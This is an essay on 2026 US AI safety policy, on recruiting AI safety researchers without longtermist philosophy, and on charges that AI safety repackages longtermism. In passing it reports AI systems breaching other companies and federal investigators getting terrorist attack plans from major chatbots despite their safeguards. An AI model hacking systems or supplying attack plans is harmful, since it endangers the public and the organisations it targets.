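The White House has listed most of its decisions in *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) and *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The table adds the main decisions on testing and chip exports.

| Date | American decision | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
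| January 2025 | Trump reverses Biden's AI policies | Faster development, fewer safety duties |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Testing continues with a narrower remit |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, with nearly a hundred federal actions | Mostly faster development, plus some safety research and biosecurity |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI | Faster development |
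| November 2025 | Approval of advanced chips for companies in the Gulf | Faster development abroad |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Fewer rules |
| May 2026 | Testing agreements with three more developers | More safety |
| June 2026 | Order on voluntary hacking tests | Some safety, no obligations |
| September 2026 | Trump asks companies to police themselves | Depends on the companies |

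The decisions to speed up are larger and have more force than the testing, which is voluntary and whose terms have weakened. Early drafts of the June order asked for 90 days of access to a model before release, but the final version asks for 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Three weeks after Trump gave the NSA's director the job of identifying the AI models most capable of hacking, parts of the agency lost access to one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, in a dispute between the company and the government.

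The centre itself is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent head in November 2026, had stopped publishing its research, and had begun reporting informally to the White House, which critics fear will let politics influence its findings. If officials really believed that these systems threatened the nation, a budget this size would be hard to explain. (Shulman and Thornley's cautious sums would support spending far more.)

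Even the rivalry with China has not consistently limited the spread of powerful chips. The Commerce Department allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates and another in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, saying this would promote "American AI dominance". In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful though not its newest chip, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. That was a serious setback for anyone who supported export controls to gain time for safety. In these decisions, the administration seems to equate security with the world's dependence on American products.

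The security argument is at most partly to blame for this. Trump cancelled Biden's policies within days of taking office, before the centre was renamed, and he would probably have favoured fast development whatever safety advocates said. Without a national security purpose, his administration might have closed the institute. The argument plausibly preserved, and somewhat enlarged, the government's ability to test AI for hacking and weapons risks. It may also have helped to secure the June order, which came before the summer's break-ins. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that officials finished the details of the testing framework on 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had breached other companies. The order's 60-day deadline had expired on 1 August, so the break-ins need not have prompted the framework.

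Testing also matters only if someone acts on the results. In October Scale AI published a chemistry test, built with the centre, on a subject the government had chosen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the test put 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses to about 30 advanced models. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that in November federal investigators got detailed plans for attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite their safeguards. The security argument is strongest for dangers such as AI helping terrorists, but no federal rule yet required the companies to fix the problem.

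## Can AI safety researchers be recruited without longtermist philosophy?

Governments now test dangerous AI models, which requires researchers who understand how those models go wrong. For about a decade, many such people came to the work through moral philosophy. They first encountered effective altruism, where they learned to compare ways of doing good by their results, and then the argument that most of the people they could help had not been born yet. They asked what might ruin those people's future, which led them to engineered pandemics and AI.

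Some of the people who now train newcomers entered the field through effective altruism. Ryan Kidd is co-head of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. He was a physicist who discovered effective altruism during his doctorate, according to the BlueDot Stories podcast *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. Dewi Erwan runs BlueDot Impact, which teaches free online courses on AI risk. He used to be executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge, according to *Episode 56* of the podcast Hear This Idea.

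There was always at least one way into AI safety besides longtermist philosophy. Many prominent researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and his very long Harry Potter fan fiction with their decision to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

### Zabel's case for a shorter route

Claire Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy was funding much of the recruitment through effective altruism and longtermism when she argued against relying on it. She worried that both philosophies put off useful people, because effective altruism involves helping beings they may feel nothing for and longtermism involves caring about beings very far away in time and space. She was thinking of people who might agree with these ideas but then do something they found more exciting, rather than people who rejected them outright.

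Zabel asked readers to imagine waking up with no memory of their movement and learning that dangerous technology might be close. She argued that they would be unlikely to invent effective altruism and longtermism as the best way to recruit help. They would try to convince others that the danger was large and near, and anyone who believed that would need no other argument for helping. Her own version of the message was that you and the people you love might die because a small group is being reckless with technology, and that trying to stop them is noble.

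Some invented numbers show why the extra steps matter. Suppose 40% of an audience accepts effective altruism, 40% of those accept longtermism, and 40% of those come to believe that AI is dangerous:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

A recruiter who began with the danger from AI would convince 40%. The real gap is probably smaller, because people who enjoy the philosophy may be unusually open to the claim about AI, and the few who accept all three steps may also be the most committed.

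Zabel had three other reasons. Much of the good done in global health and farm animal welfare comes from people with no interest in effective altruism, and she expected the same to be true of existential risk. She felt uneasy about introducing people to a broad movement while expecting them to end up working on one part of it. Some effective altruists who worked on poverty or animals also felt that the emphasis on AI was damaging their reputations and taking over their conferences. She wanted a moderate shift of effort for a few years, and thought recruitment through effective altruism should stay strong.

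Zabel also reported evidence against her own position. In 2022 she knew relatively few people working full-time on risks from AI or biotechnology who had been drawn in by the existential risk argument alone, though she thought this was less true a year later. The share who had come through effective altruism was larger than she would have expected, even allowing for the fact that recruiters had mostly been looking there. This is one funder's impression and not a count, but few people were better placed to judge.

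### What the philosophy might add

Several people who replied to Zabel feared that recruits without the philosophy would not move to other causes if priorities changed. One asked what would have happened if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and just told people that some charities are extremely effective. That would have been enough to get donations for bednets, but the movement might have taken much longer to notice AI. Another, Jelle Donders, argued that an effective altruist will take existential risk seriously for as long as it is a top priority, but someone recruited only for existential risk has no reason to consider other causes.

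Zabel accepted part of this. She could imagine that the welfare of digital minds might come to seem more important than preventing misaligned AI, and that the two aims might conflict, in which case colleagues who cared only about survival would be less helpful. She didn't think this outweighed the case for recruiting them. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are about right, a researcher hired today may spend most of the crucial period on the problem that attracted them, so their inflexibility would matter little. But rapid progress in AI could change which problem is most urgent several times within a few years.

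Donders also thought that a movement built on existential risk alone could become dogmatic, because its members would understand less of the argument and compare fewer causes. One commenter made a similar claim in the 2025 discussion of *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important*. The commenter strongly believed that longtermist writing, including its philosophical parts, had significantly affected most of the influential technical researchers in AI safety. In the commenter's experience, most of the people who tried to think clearly about how wild the future could be were also longtermists, and other people's safety research often suffered because they hadn't thought concretely about extreme scenarios.

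The post's author agreed that longtermism had motivated many people, but saw a 10–40% chance that it had driven away less philosophical people who would have done useful work. Neither side had counted the people motivated or driven away. Even if the commenter is right about the field's leading researchers, they may have read longtermists because they already liked thinking about strange futures. The commenter also wouldn't have been surprised if those researchers thought such writing was no use for the people they wanted to hire.

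MATS has repeatedly organised workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy for its fellows, but they have drawn less interest than its seminars. This may be because many new researchers don't much want to think about extreme scenarios, or just because fellows are busy during the 12-week programme.

The other worry is about recruits' motives. Some people told Zabel that they particularly wanted altruists who care about the whole world to work on transformative technology. In 2025, the commenter who defended longtermist writing guessed that the few non-longtermists in the San Francisco area who thought about wild futures mostly didn't then act very thoughtfully or altruistically.

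One person who replied to Zabel had made preventing existential risk from AI a life's mission, but rejected utilitarianism, was not a longtermist and cared far more about friends and family than about strangers. This commenter was also willing to hire people whose only interest was the mathematics. By the commenter's standards, a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would be about as bad as extinction, whereas Parfit thought extinction would be much worse. That disagreement might matter if researchers had to choose between preventing a disaster and building refuges, but it makes little difference to someone trying to stop an AI from taking over.

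Nick Laing, another commenter, doubted that fear would hold people's attention. He pointed out that religions, the civil rights movement and socialism all rest on developed systems of thought. He expected many people to agree that we might all die but few to devote their lives to preventing it. He suggested that someone start a group without drawing on effective altruists and see what happened.

Honesty was also in dispute. Zabel thought it slightly misleading to recruit for AI safety in the name of effective altruism. One reply said it could be just as misleading for longtermists to persuade others with arguments they don't find the most compelling, unless they are open about it. Another said that recruiters who talk about your loved ones dying, but work only on disasters that kill everyone, aren't following their own argument, and should also care about a nuclear war or pandemic that kills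 90% of people.

### What researchers and effective altruists believe

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports on the values of about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. AE Studio, which also does alignment research, recruited almost all of them through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers. The researchers scored significantly lower than the effective altruists on compassion in a standard questionnaire about moral values, and tended to value liberty more. Neither group cared much about tradition. About 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves politically progressive.

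So by 2024 the people doing the research already differed from the movement that had supplied many of them. The lower compassion scores may reassure people who think the work doesn't depend on unusual altruism and worry those who think it should. But the survey is weak evidence about recruits from outside the movement, because a researcher who had never heard of either website probably wouldn't have seen the invitation.

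AE Studio asked the effective altruists about longtermism but did not ask the alignment researchers. Around 25% of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus and around 45% disagreed, although they had expected other effective altruists to be much more supportive. They also rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. AE Studio concluded that effective altruists had "lukewarm views about longtermism".

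David Moss of Rethink Priorities, which runs the much larger EA Survey, disputed this. In his data, global poverty was only slightly ahead of AI risk across the whole movement, and animal welfare was well behind both. The people most involved, including more than 500 who worked for effective altruist organisations, put AI and biosecurity first. AE Studio replied that its respondents were also highly involved, since each spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. It added that it had asked how promising a cause was, while the EA Survey asked how much priority it should get.

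Moss's case is stronger. His sample is larger, he could compare people at every level of involvement, and "promising" is an odd word for a cause as old as global poverty. A longtermist can also think the movement shouldn't have a main focus. But his data don't show that people prioritise AI because of longtermism, and he warned against assuming it, since those who prioritise AI might just differ from others in what kinds of evidence they trust. More EA Survey respondents agreed than disagreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, but their answers formed two camps. A recruiter who led with that claim would have chosen one that even committed effective altruists were divided on.

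### The people who apply now

AI safety programmes have no shortage of applicants. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about 4% in summer 2025. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts earlier. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes this year and notes that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

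Most of this growth came after organisations had begun to drop longtermist language, so the field can evidently attract applicants without it. But the new language may not be why they came. ChatGPT also made AI a much more popular career, and MATS offers $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and money for computing.

It is harder to tell whether the applicants come from different backgrounds. MATS thinks its pool is becoming slightly less credentialed. In its figures, the share of applicants with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then fell to 8% in 2026. But the 2026 education data cover only about three-quarters of applicants, while earlier data covered nearly all of them, so missing answers may explain much of the drop.

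MATS checks whether people want to work on AI safety "for the right reasons". In 2026 it asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference order. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors put 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth on their lists of preferred candidates, compared with 3.8% of the bottom fifth. Most of that gap arose because low scorers tended to drop out before mentors saw them. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in predicted almost nothing.

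A test like this measures agreement about which dangers are serious, which is close to what Zabel wanted recruiters to look for. It can't show a person's motives. Someone might give the expected ranking because they fear for their children, care about people in the year 3000, or have carefully read what the field's leaders have written.

MATS said on a computational linguistics mailing list that 80% of fellows who finished its programme before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. In a 2025 survey answered by 123 former fellows, respondents most often credited the programme with improving their research skills (32 people), strengthening their résumés (30), and giving them professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS cautions that successful and engaged alumni were probably more likely to reply.

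In an earlier MATS survey, three former fellows said they were working on AI capabilities, which generally means making AI more powerful. People who worry about recruits' motives would predict this, but all three had finished the programme by early 2024, in its first years, so their choices aren't evidence against the newer way of recruiting.

Employers seem to care more about ability and trust than moral views. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They wanted researchers who could choose good projects and work with little supervision, and for policy jobs they wanted people who understood how governments work. At the leading AI companies, strong commitment to the mission could help an outside candidate get a safety research job. Some interviewees also wanted training in forecasting and in judging which threats are plausible. The 2025 commenter credited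 longtermists with roughly this skill, but the interviewees treated it as something a programme could teach.

They most trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they respected. This could limit how far a new recruiting message opens up the field. Transformer describes a community in which researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, colleagues or partners. An engineer with no interest in effective altruism may still need a reference from somebody who entered the field through it.

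### How programmes describe the work

BlueDot Impact aims *AGI Strategy*, the course most of its students take first, at people who doubt that "the people building AGI have a serious plan". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) The course page mentions neither effective altruism nor future generations. It quotes warnings from Dario Amodei, Ursula von der Leyen and Google's chief executive, and lists teachers, lawyers and community organisers among recent students. BlueDot has trained 12,000 people and says its alumni now work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British AI Security Institute and NATO, among others.

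Other programmes use similarly practical language:

| Programme | How it describes the work or the people it wants |
|---|---|
| MATS | "ambitious people from a wide range of backgrounds" |
| GovAI, a research centre on AI governance | People who want to "help decision-makers navigate the transition" to advanced AI |
| ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge | "mitigating risks from frontier AI" |
| ML4Good, which runs short training camps | People "motivated about making an impact in AI Safety" |

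The GovAI wording comes from its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, and the ERA wording from C2D3's *ERA*, a notice on a Cambridge University site. None of these phrases gives a reason why the work matters. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that its founding premise, that AI would probably transform the world, was speculative ten years ago, and that the question now is what decision-makers should do about it. The programmes can mostly look for people who already believe what Zabel wanted recruiters to argue.

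BlueDot Impact openly recruits people without appealing to longtermist philosophy. In *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*, it says it rejects more than half of applicants and looks for people who are already acting on their concern by writing, building things or talking to people in the field. It advises anyone who hasn't yet thought seriously about the risks to take a two-hour introductory course first, and directs people interested in biased hiring software elsewhere. So BlueDot no longer asks newcomers to accept a moral theory, but it still expects them to worry about the most powerful systems rather than AI in general.

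University groups are part of this newer route too. ML4Good (2026) looks for applicants who have taken a first step, such as finishing a BlueDot or university course or going to a local university group's events.

Milos Borenovic is the kind of experienced recruit that Zabel hoped for. He has a doctorate in electrical engineering and stepped down as a chief executive to work on AI safety. He told the podcast BlueDot Stories that he got into the field through BlueDot's courses. He had also spent 20 years as a volunteer mountain rescuer. BlueDot produces the podcast and naturally chooses its successes, but his case shows that a person can bring unselfish motives to the field without getting them from its philosophy.

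Recruiters now look for talent in groups where few people have heard of longtermism. In MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, a description of a 2026 project, Erwan invites fellows to try persuading a group such as "elite military units" or mathematics olympiad winners to commit to AI safety. In *Startup studio*, BlueDot Impact estimates that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety and says the field needs 100,000 by 2030. A philosophical movement seems unlikely to supply a fiftyfold increase in that time.

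The field may not be able to use these recruits, though. By Żurek's figures, about as many fellows will finish training in 2026 as the whole field employs full-time. The field lacks experienced managers, grantmakers and senior researchers who can supervise others, so Zabel's argument is most useful now for recruiting mid-career people. One commenter told her in 2023 that senior professionals tend to care more about a specific subject, such as AI safety or biosecurity, than about existential risk in general. If so, recruiters should probably leave out existential risk in general as well as longtermism.

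### What a fair test would measure

Nobody has compared recruiting with longtermist arguments to recruiting without them, and there is little good evidence that the training programmes work. Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part. BlueDot reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months but didn't define the term. Many participants might have entered the field anyway. In one MATS survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend.

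Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed. Researchers could check public records to see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Application scores are imprecise, so the two groups should be about equally able, and any later difference between them is probably due to the programme. MATS (2026) provides some evidence of this imprecision, since application materials explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings.

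In the discussion that followed, Kidd said that MATS mainly aims to get strong people into the field faster, and that choosing fellows at random would waste volunteer mentors' time. Thomas-Walters replied that her method does not require random selection, because the programmes already have the scores. Someone who had worked with ML4Good raised a harder problem, which is that a programme may do most of its good through its best two or three participants, who are never near the cutoff.

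Even a good study of this kind would measure the effect of a programme, not of the argument that brought people to it. A large introductory course could compare the arguments by randomly sending people one of two invitations, one about future generations and the other about the danger to people now alive, and then opening each group's course with the same argument as its invitation. Starting with the invitations matters because people put off by the philosophy never apply. The researchers would then need to track how many people from each group entered the field, how good their work was, and how many left to make AI more powerful. They could also give both groups an unfamiliar scenario and ask experts to judge the reasoning without knowing which invitation each person had received.

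If 2% of one group and 3% of the other ended up working in the field, the study would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. BlueDot could enroll that many over time, but MATS, with about 120 fellows in a cohort, could not.

The hardest thing to test in an experiment would be whether recruits change direction when priorities do, since that takes years and a real change in priorities. The best evidence available is the history of effective altruism. Many of its members moved from global poverty to AI after hearing the arguments, which suggests that the philosophy can make people willing to switch, though many others heard the same arguments and did not switch.

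## Is the new framing a repackaging of the old one?

Zabel and her critics argued about whether recruiters were being open with students. Many people outside the movement have a harsher suspicion about AI safety as a whole. They suspect that longtermists have kept their beliefs and plans and merely found a reason that more people will accept.

Changing an argument to suit an audience can be honest. A doctor who cares about a patient's lungs may also mention the price of cigarettes, which is fine as long as the price is accurate and the doctor doesn't deny caring about lungs. The charge of repackaging is serious only if the new reason misleads people about what they are supporting.

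### The same ideology under new words

Émile Torres, a philosopher who turned against longtermism after many years in the community, made the charge of repackaging before most of the language had changed. During the publicity for *What We Owe the Future*, Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, argued that the public version of longtermism was itself marketing. The main evidence was a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill weighed a weaker and a stronger definition, close to what he later called longtermism and strong longtermism. He thought the stronger view was probably right, but he preferred the weaker definition because it already appealed to much of the public and he thought longtermists would achieve most of what they wanted if people accepted it.

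MacAskill chose his definition of longtermism partly for its appeal, but he explained the choice in public. The definition also didn't commit him to anything he didn't believe, since anyone who thinks the long-term future matters most also thinks it matters a great deal.

MacAskill's omissions are easier to object to. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), notes that he defends the weaker doctrine in work for the public and the stronger one in scholarly writing. Torres adds that *What We Owe the Future* barely mentions digital people (conscious minds living in computer simulations), although Greaves and MacAskill had estimated in a paper that the Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵ of them. MacAskill told a Reddit user who asked about this that he had wanted to discuss digital minds but ran out of space, and he linked to a paper on the subject. Torres guessed that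 he was really afraid of sounding too strange. Whatever the reason, most readers of the book would not have known to ask about the omission.

In spring 2023, Crary expected the movement to survive the FTX scandal, describing it as "well-positioned to repair its reputation" and to go on recruiting earnest people. Most of the renaming came later that year, so her prediction looks good, although she did not discuss changes of wording. Her main objection is that longtermism draws attention away from present suffering and leaves alone the economic system she blames for it. She accepts that many longtermists are sincere but doesn't think this excuses them. Removing every reference to future generations would not by itself answer her objection.

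Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Torres have argued that these beliefs are much older than their current names. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) blamed effective altruism for driving AI research into a race to spread harmful systems. She and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism (which seeks to radically enhance human beings through technology), extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres points out that there were longtermists before anyone coined the word, and treats the seven movements as one continuous entity from the late 1980s to the present. If the ideology existed before it had a name, it could presumably continue without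 one. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, argues that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

The movements are connected. Bostrom, for example, took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. But a shared history doesn't show what any particular person believes now. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the label explains much, since many effective altruists accept the arguments about AI without accepting transhumanism. A forum post, *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, points out similar carelessness in Torres's earlier essays. Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but left out the opening words, which limited the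 claim to "standard utilitarians", a group that doesn't include Bostrom.

Much of this quarrel comes down to a disagreement about AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) suggests that it stems partly from how likely each side thinks it is that AI will escape human control. Someone who considers the chance negligible will look for a reason other than the risk itself why intelligent people keep warning about it, and a hidden ideology or a financial interest is a natural guess. Since the break-ins of 2026, it is harder to believe that nobody could be worried about loss of control itself.

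Torres has made a more specific accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* hides what they want. Readers naturally take the book to mean that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares hope to build it once they know how to do so safely. Torres also says that they count technologically altered descendants as part of "humanity". By that definition, our own species could die out without humanity going extinct. Yudkowsky has said he would sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only reliable way to create godlike minds that cared about each other, though he insisted that this isn't the choice we face.

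Someone who pledged to march to keep *Homo sapiens* going would want to know this. But Torres found the evidence in public statements by Yudkowsky and his institute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in a 2024 report that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the value of non-human minds on the book's own website. The disagreement also makes no difference to their present demand. Torres agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, and wants a permanent ban on building one. The two sides would want different things only if somebody claimed to have made superintelligence safe.

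### Crowding out and hidden influence

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a different complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms that AI causes now, but they don't accuse anyone of concealment. In their account, the enormous numbers in longtermist calculations outweigh everything else, and human rights and dignity are left out because nobody can quantify them. They say the conclusion looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction, and suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their profits.

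Present-generation arguments avoid part of this criticism. Loi and his colleagues write that the two kinds of concern will stay at odds until longtermists give up methods that assign overwhelming value to preventing unlikely extinctions. Someone who counts only the living has given up those methods, and has to show that the danger is reasonably likely. The expected loss can still be very large, as it is for anyone who accepts Hubinger's 10%. AlgorithmWatch would then have to dispute the probability. Its paper calls AGI a speculative assumption, but predates both the break-ins and the latest forecasts. Settling AlgorithmWatch's complaint about resources would require looking at funders' budgets, whichever argument the funders use.

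Critics in American politics have alleged something closer to a secret plan. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Fortune (2023) called this "covertly wielding influence".

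The accusations of secrecy in the Politico report came from people the reporters interviewed. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said the arrangement suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He wanted full disclosure of where the fellows were coming from. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said, "It's all kind of hidden."

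A good deal of it wasn't. Horizon described fellows and their placements on its website, and Open Philanthropy stated on its own that they would help to draft legislation. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied that the fellowship pursued particular policies or selected people who believed in long-term AI risks. Politico did find two awkward documents, however:

- In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". The same document promised ideological diversity, but the sentence about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.
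- In April 2023 a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI. He said that about 40 congressional staff had seen it, and asked recipients to keep the document and its authorship off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan wasn't final.

These are reasons to want better disclosure of funding and authorship, but they are poor evidence of repackaging. The critics in Politico's first article objected that the network talked too much about the apocalypse. In its second, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, sceptical researchers complained that the same money was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. These complaints suggest that the network was not hiding its belief in existential risk.

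David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the most sweeping version of the charge in November 2025. He blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded with more than $1 billion from effective altruist donors (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few people, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money". He also accused Anthropic of supporting regulation that would hold back its competitors (Gizmodo, *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*).

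The criticism that funding is concentrated is fair, and it matters to anyone who presents the field as a grassroots movement. The survey proves very little, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much philanthropists spend on AI safety. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. The message tests that Trippenbach and colleagues ran a month before Sacks's post support Adelstein, since extinction came last. If donors had bought American opinion, Americans would probably have adopted more of the argument the donors were funding.

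### The complaint from inside

Effective altruists raised a more precise objection. Barnes wrote that it is probably wrong to persuade people to do something for reason X when you want them to do it for reason Y and aren't open about it. He thought that dropping longtermist language for public relations, with no change in motive, would be "somewhat deceptive".

He also described the practical harm. Suppose that work on catastrophic risk is the best use of a donor's money only if longtermism is true, and that philosophers then find a fatal flaw in longtermism. Donors who knew the real argument would move their money to global health or animal welfare, but those who had heard only about the danger to themselves would keep funding work on catastrophic risk, because nobody had told them that the case for it depended on longtermism.

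One person who replied to Barnes thought that the dishonesty had come earlier, and that talking about global catastrophic risk was an improvement. This commenter was angry with Nanda, Alexander and Zabel for proposing to tell people that AI or a pandemic might kill them and everyone they know. The commenter called this "very misleading" from anyone who takes seriously only the disasters that kill everybody. By the commenter's estimate, effective altruists would not usually call a catastrophe existential if more than about 0.01% of people survived, which is 800,000 out of eight billion. An event could therefore kill 9,999 people in every 10,000 and not be one the speaker was working to prevent, though the listener might have expected it to count.

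The repackaging objection is much stronger for pandemics than for AI. Vitalik Buterin argued in 2022 that even a terrible engineered pandemic would be more likely to kill 99.99% of people than all of them, while a hostile AI would kill everyone. If he is right, preventing extinction by AI would also prevent nearly all the AI disasters that would kill a listener's family. Someone who funded only bunkers could not fairly make the same appeal, because bunkers could prevent extinction while most people died.

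Lifland had put a similar doubt to Alexander in 2022. He found the pitch somewhat dishonest because it implied that people would reach the same conclusion whether or not they cared about the future, and his own estimates didn't clearly support that. Alexander admitted that he was concerned partly because he felt human extinction would be worse than the deaths of billions, which he had not said in his essay. Lifland thought that adding this would make the pitch more honest. He cared most about being open with people who might spend their careers on the problem, somewhat less with donors, and least with policymakers. That order is hard to defend, because a policymaker acts on behalf of millions of people who never heard the pitch.

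### What defenders reply

The simplest reply is that many people in the field aren't longtermists, so they have no longtermist motive to hide. A technical AI safety researcher told Barnes this, and Nanda had said something similar the year before. For these people, the old framing was the misleading one, because it implied they were longtermists.

Defenders also argue that one conclusion can rest on several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a town builds a flood wall to protect its houses, and one councillor votes for it mainly to save the medieval church. The councillor can argue for the wall by talking only about houses without deceiving anyone, provided that the houses are worth the cost of the wall. Another of Barnes's commenters pointed out that even people who care only about their own country or family have reason to prevent a disaster that kills nearly everyone. A third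 worked at the Effective Institutions Project, where rough calculations suggested that preventing global catastrophes was hard to beat even when counting only the next ten years. That commenter had not compared it with animal welfare, and some of the estimates for donors discussed earlier point to the opposite conclusion, so this defence works better for some requests than for others.

Zabel thinks it was slightly misleading to recruit for AI safety in the name of effective altruism. A student who came to a talk about doing good with limited money might not learn for months that the organisers mostly hoped to interest people in AI. Where that happened, the new framing describes the work more honestly than the old one did.

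An organisation can believe its message and be able to defend every sentence of it, yet still give people the wrong overall impression. For example, 80,000 Hours once led its publicity with "earning to give", the idea of taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. In a passage that Torres quotes, MacAskill later explained that the charity had believed in the idea, and that it was simple, memorable and attractive to the media. He still thought that giving it so much prominence might have been a mistake.

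Organisations could also have been both popular and open. One commenter suggested talking about caring for future generations, which has warm associations and echoes environmentalist and indigenous ideas. MacAskill's earlier message tests suggest that this could have worked, since appeals to children and grandchildren did well.

### Three questions to ask a speaker

Whether someone is repackaging longtermism depends on the person and the request, so a general verdict on the field isn't much use. These questions separate the honest cases from the dishonest ones:

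1. Does the speaker believe the stated reason?
2. Would that reason, by itself, justify what the speaker is asking the audience to do?
3. Does the speaker reveal any other reason when asked?

Giving a reason you don't believe is lying. If you believe the reason and it justifies the request, you can reasonably leave out your other reasons until somebody asks. But if it is too weak to justify the request, waiting to be asked isn't good enough, because most people won't know you have other reasons.

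The technical researcher who isn't a longtermist does well, because they believe that AI could kill people now alive and have no other motive to reveal. Whether the danger justifies a whole career depends on how much one person can reduce it. The student's estimate of $450,000 a year in equivalent donations, which counts only the living, suggests that one person can reduce it enough. The researcher's employer might do worse. If its directors choose projects for the sake of the far future but send only non-longtermists to talk to journalists, the organisation misleads people even though every spokesperson tells the truth. The researcher should also name the funder when advising a government, as Skaggs wanted the congressional fellows to do.

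A longtermist funder who uses cost-benefit analysis can be just as honest, but only with the right audience. Shulman and Thornley's calculations suggest that a government would be right to spend much more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of its living citizens. A longtermist can believe that while caring about people in the year 3000, and an official who acts on it gets what the funder promised. The same argument may not be enough for a private donor choosing between AI safety and bednets, because on Thornley's figures a donor who counts only the living should choose the bednets. It also fails to justify a refuge that would save almost nobody now alive. To argue for a ban lasting many decades, the funder would have to count the cures that living people might miss.

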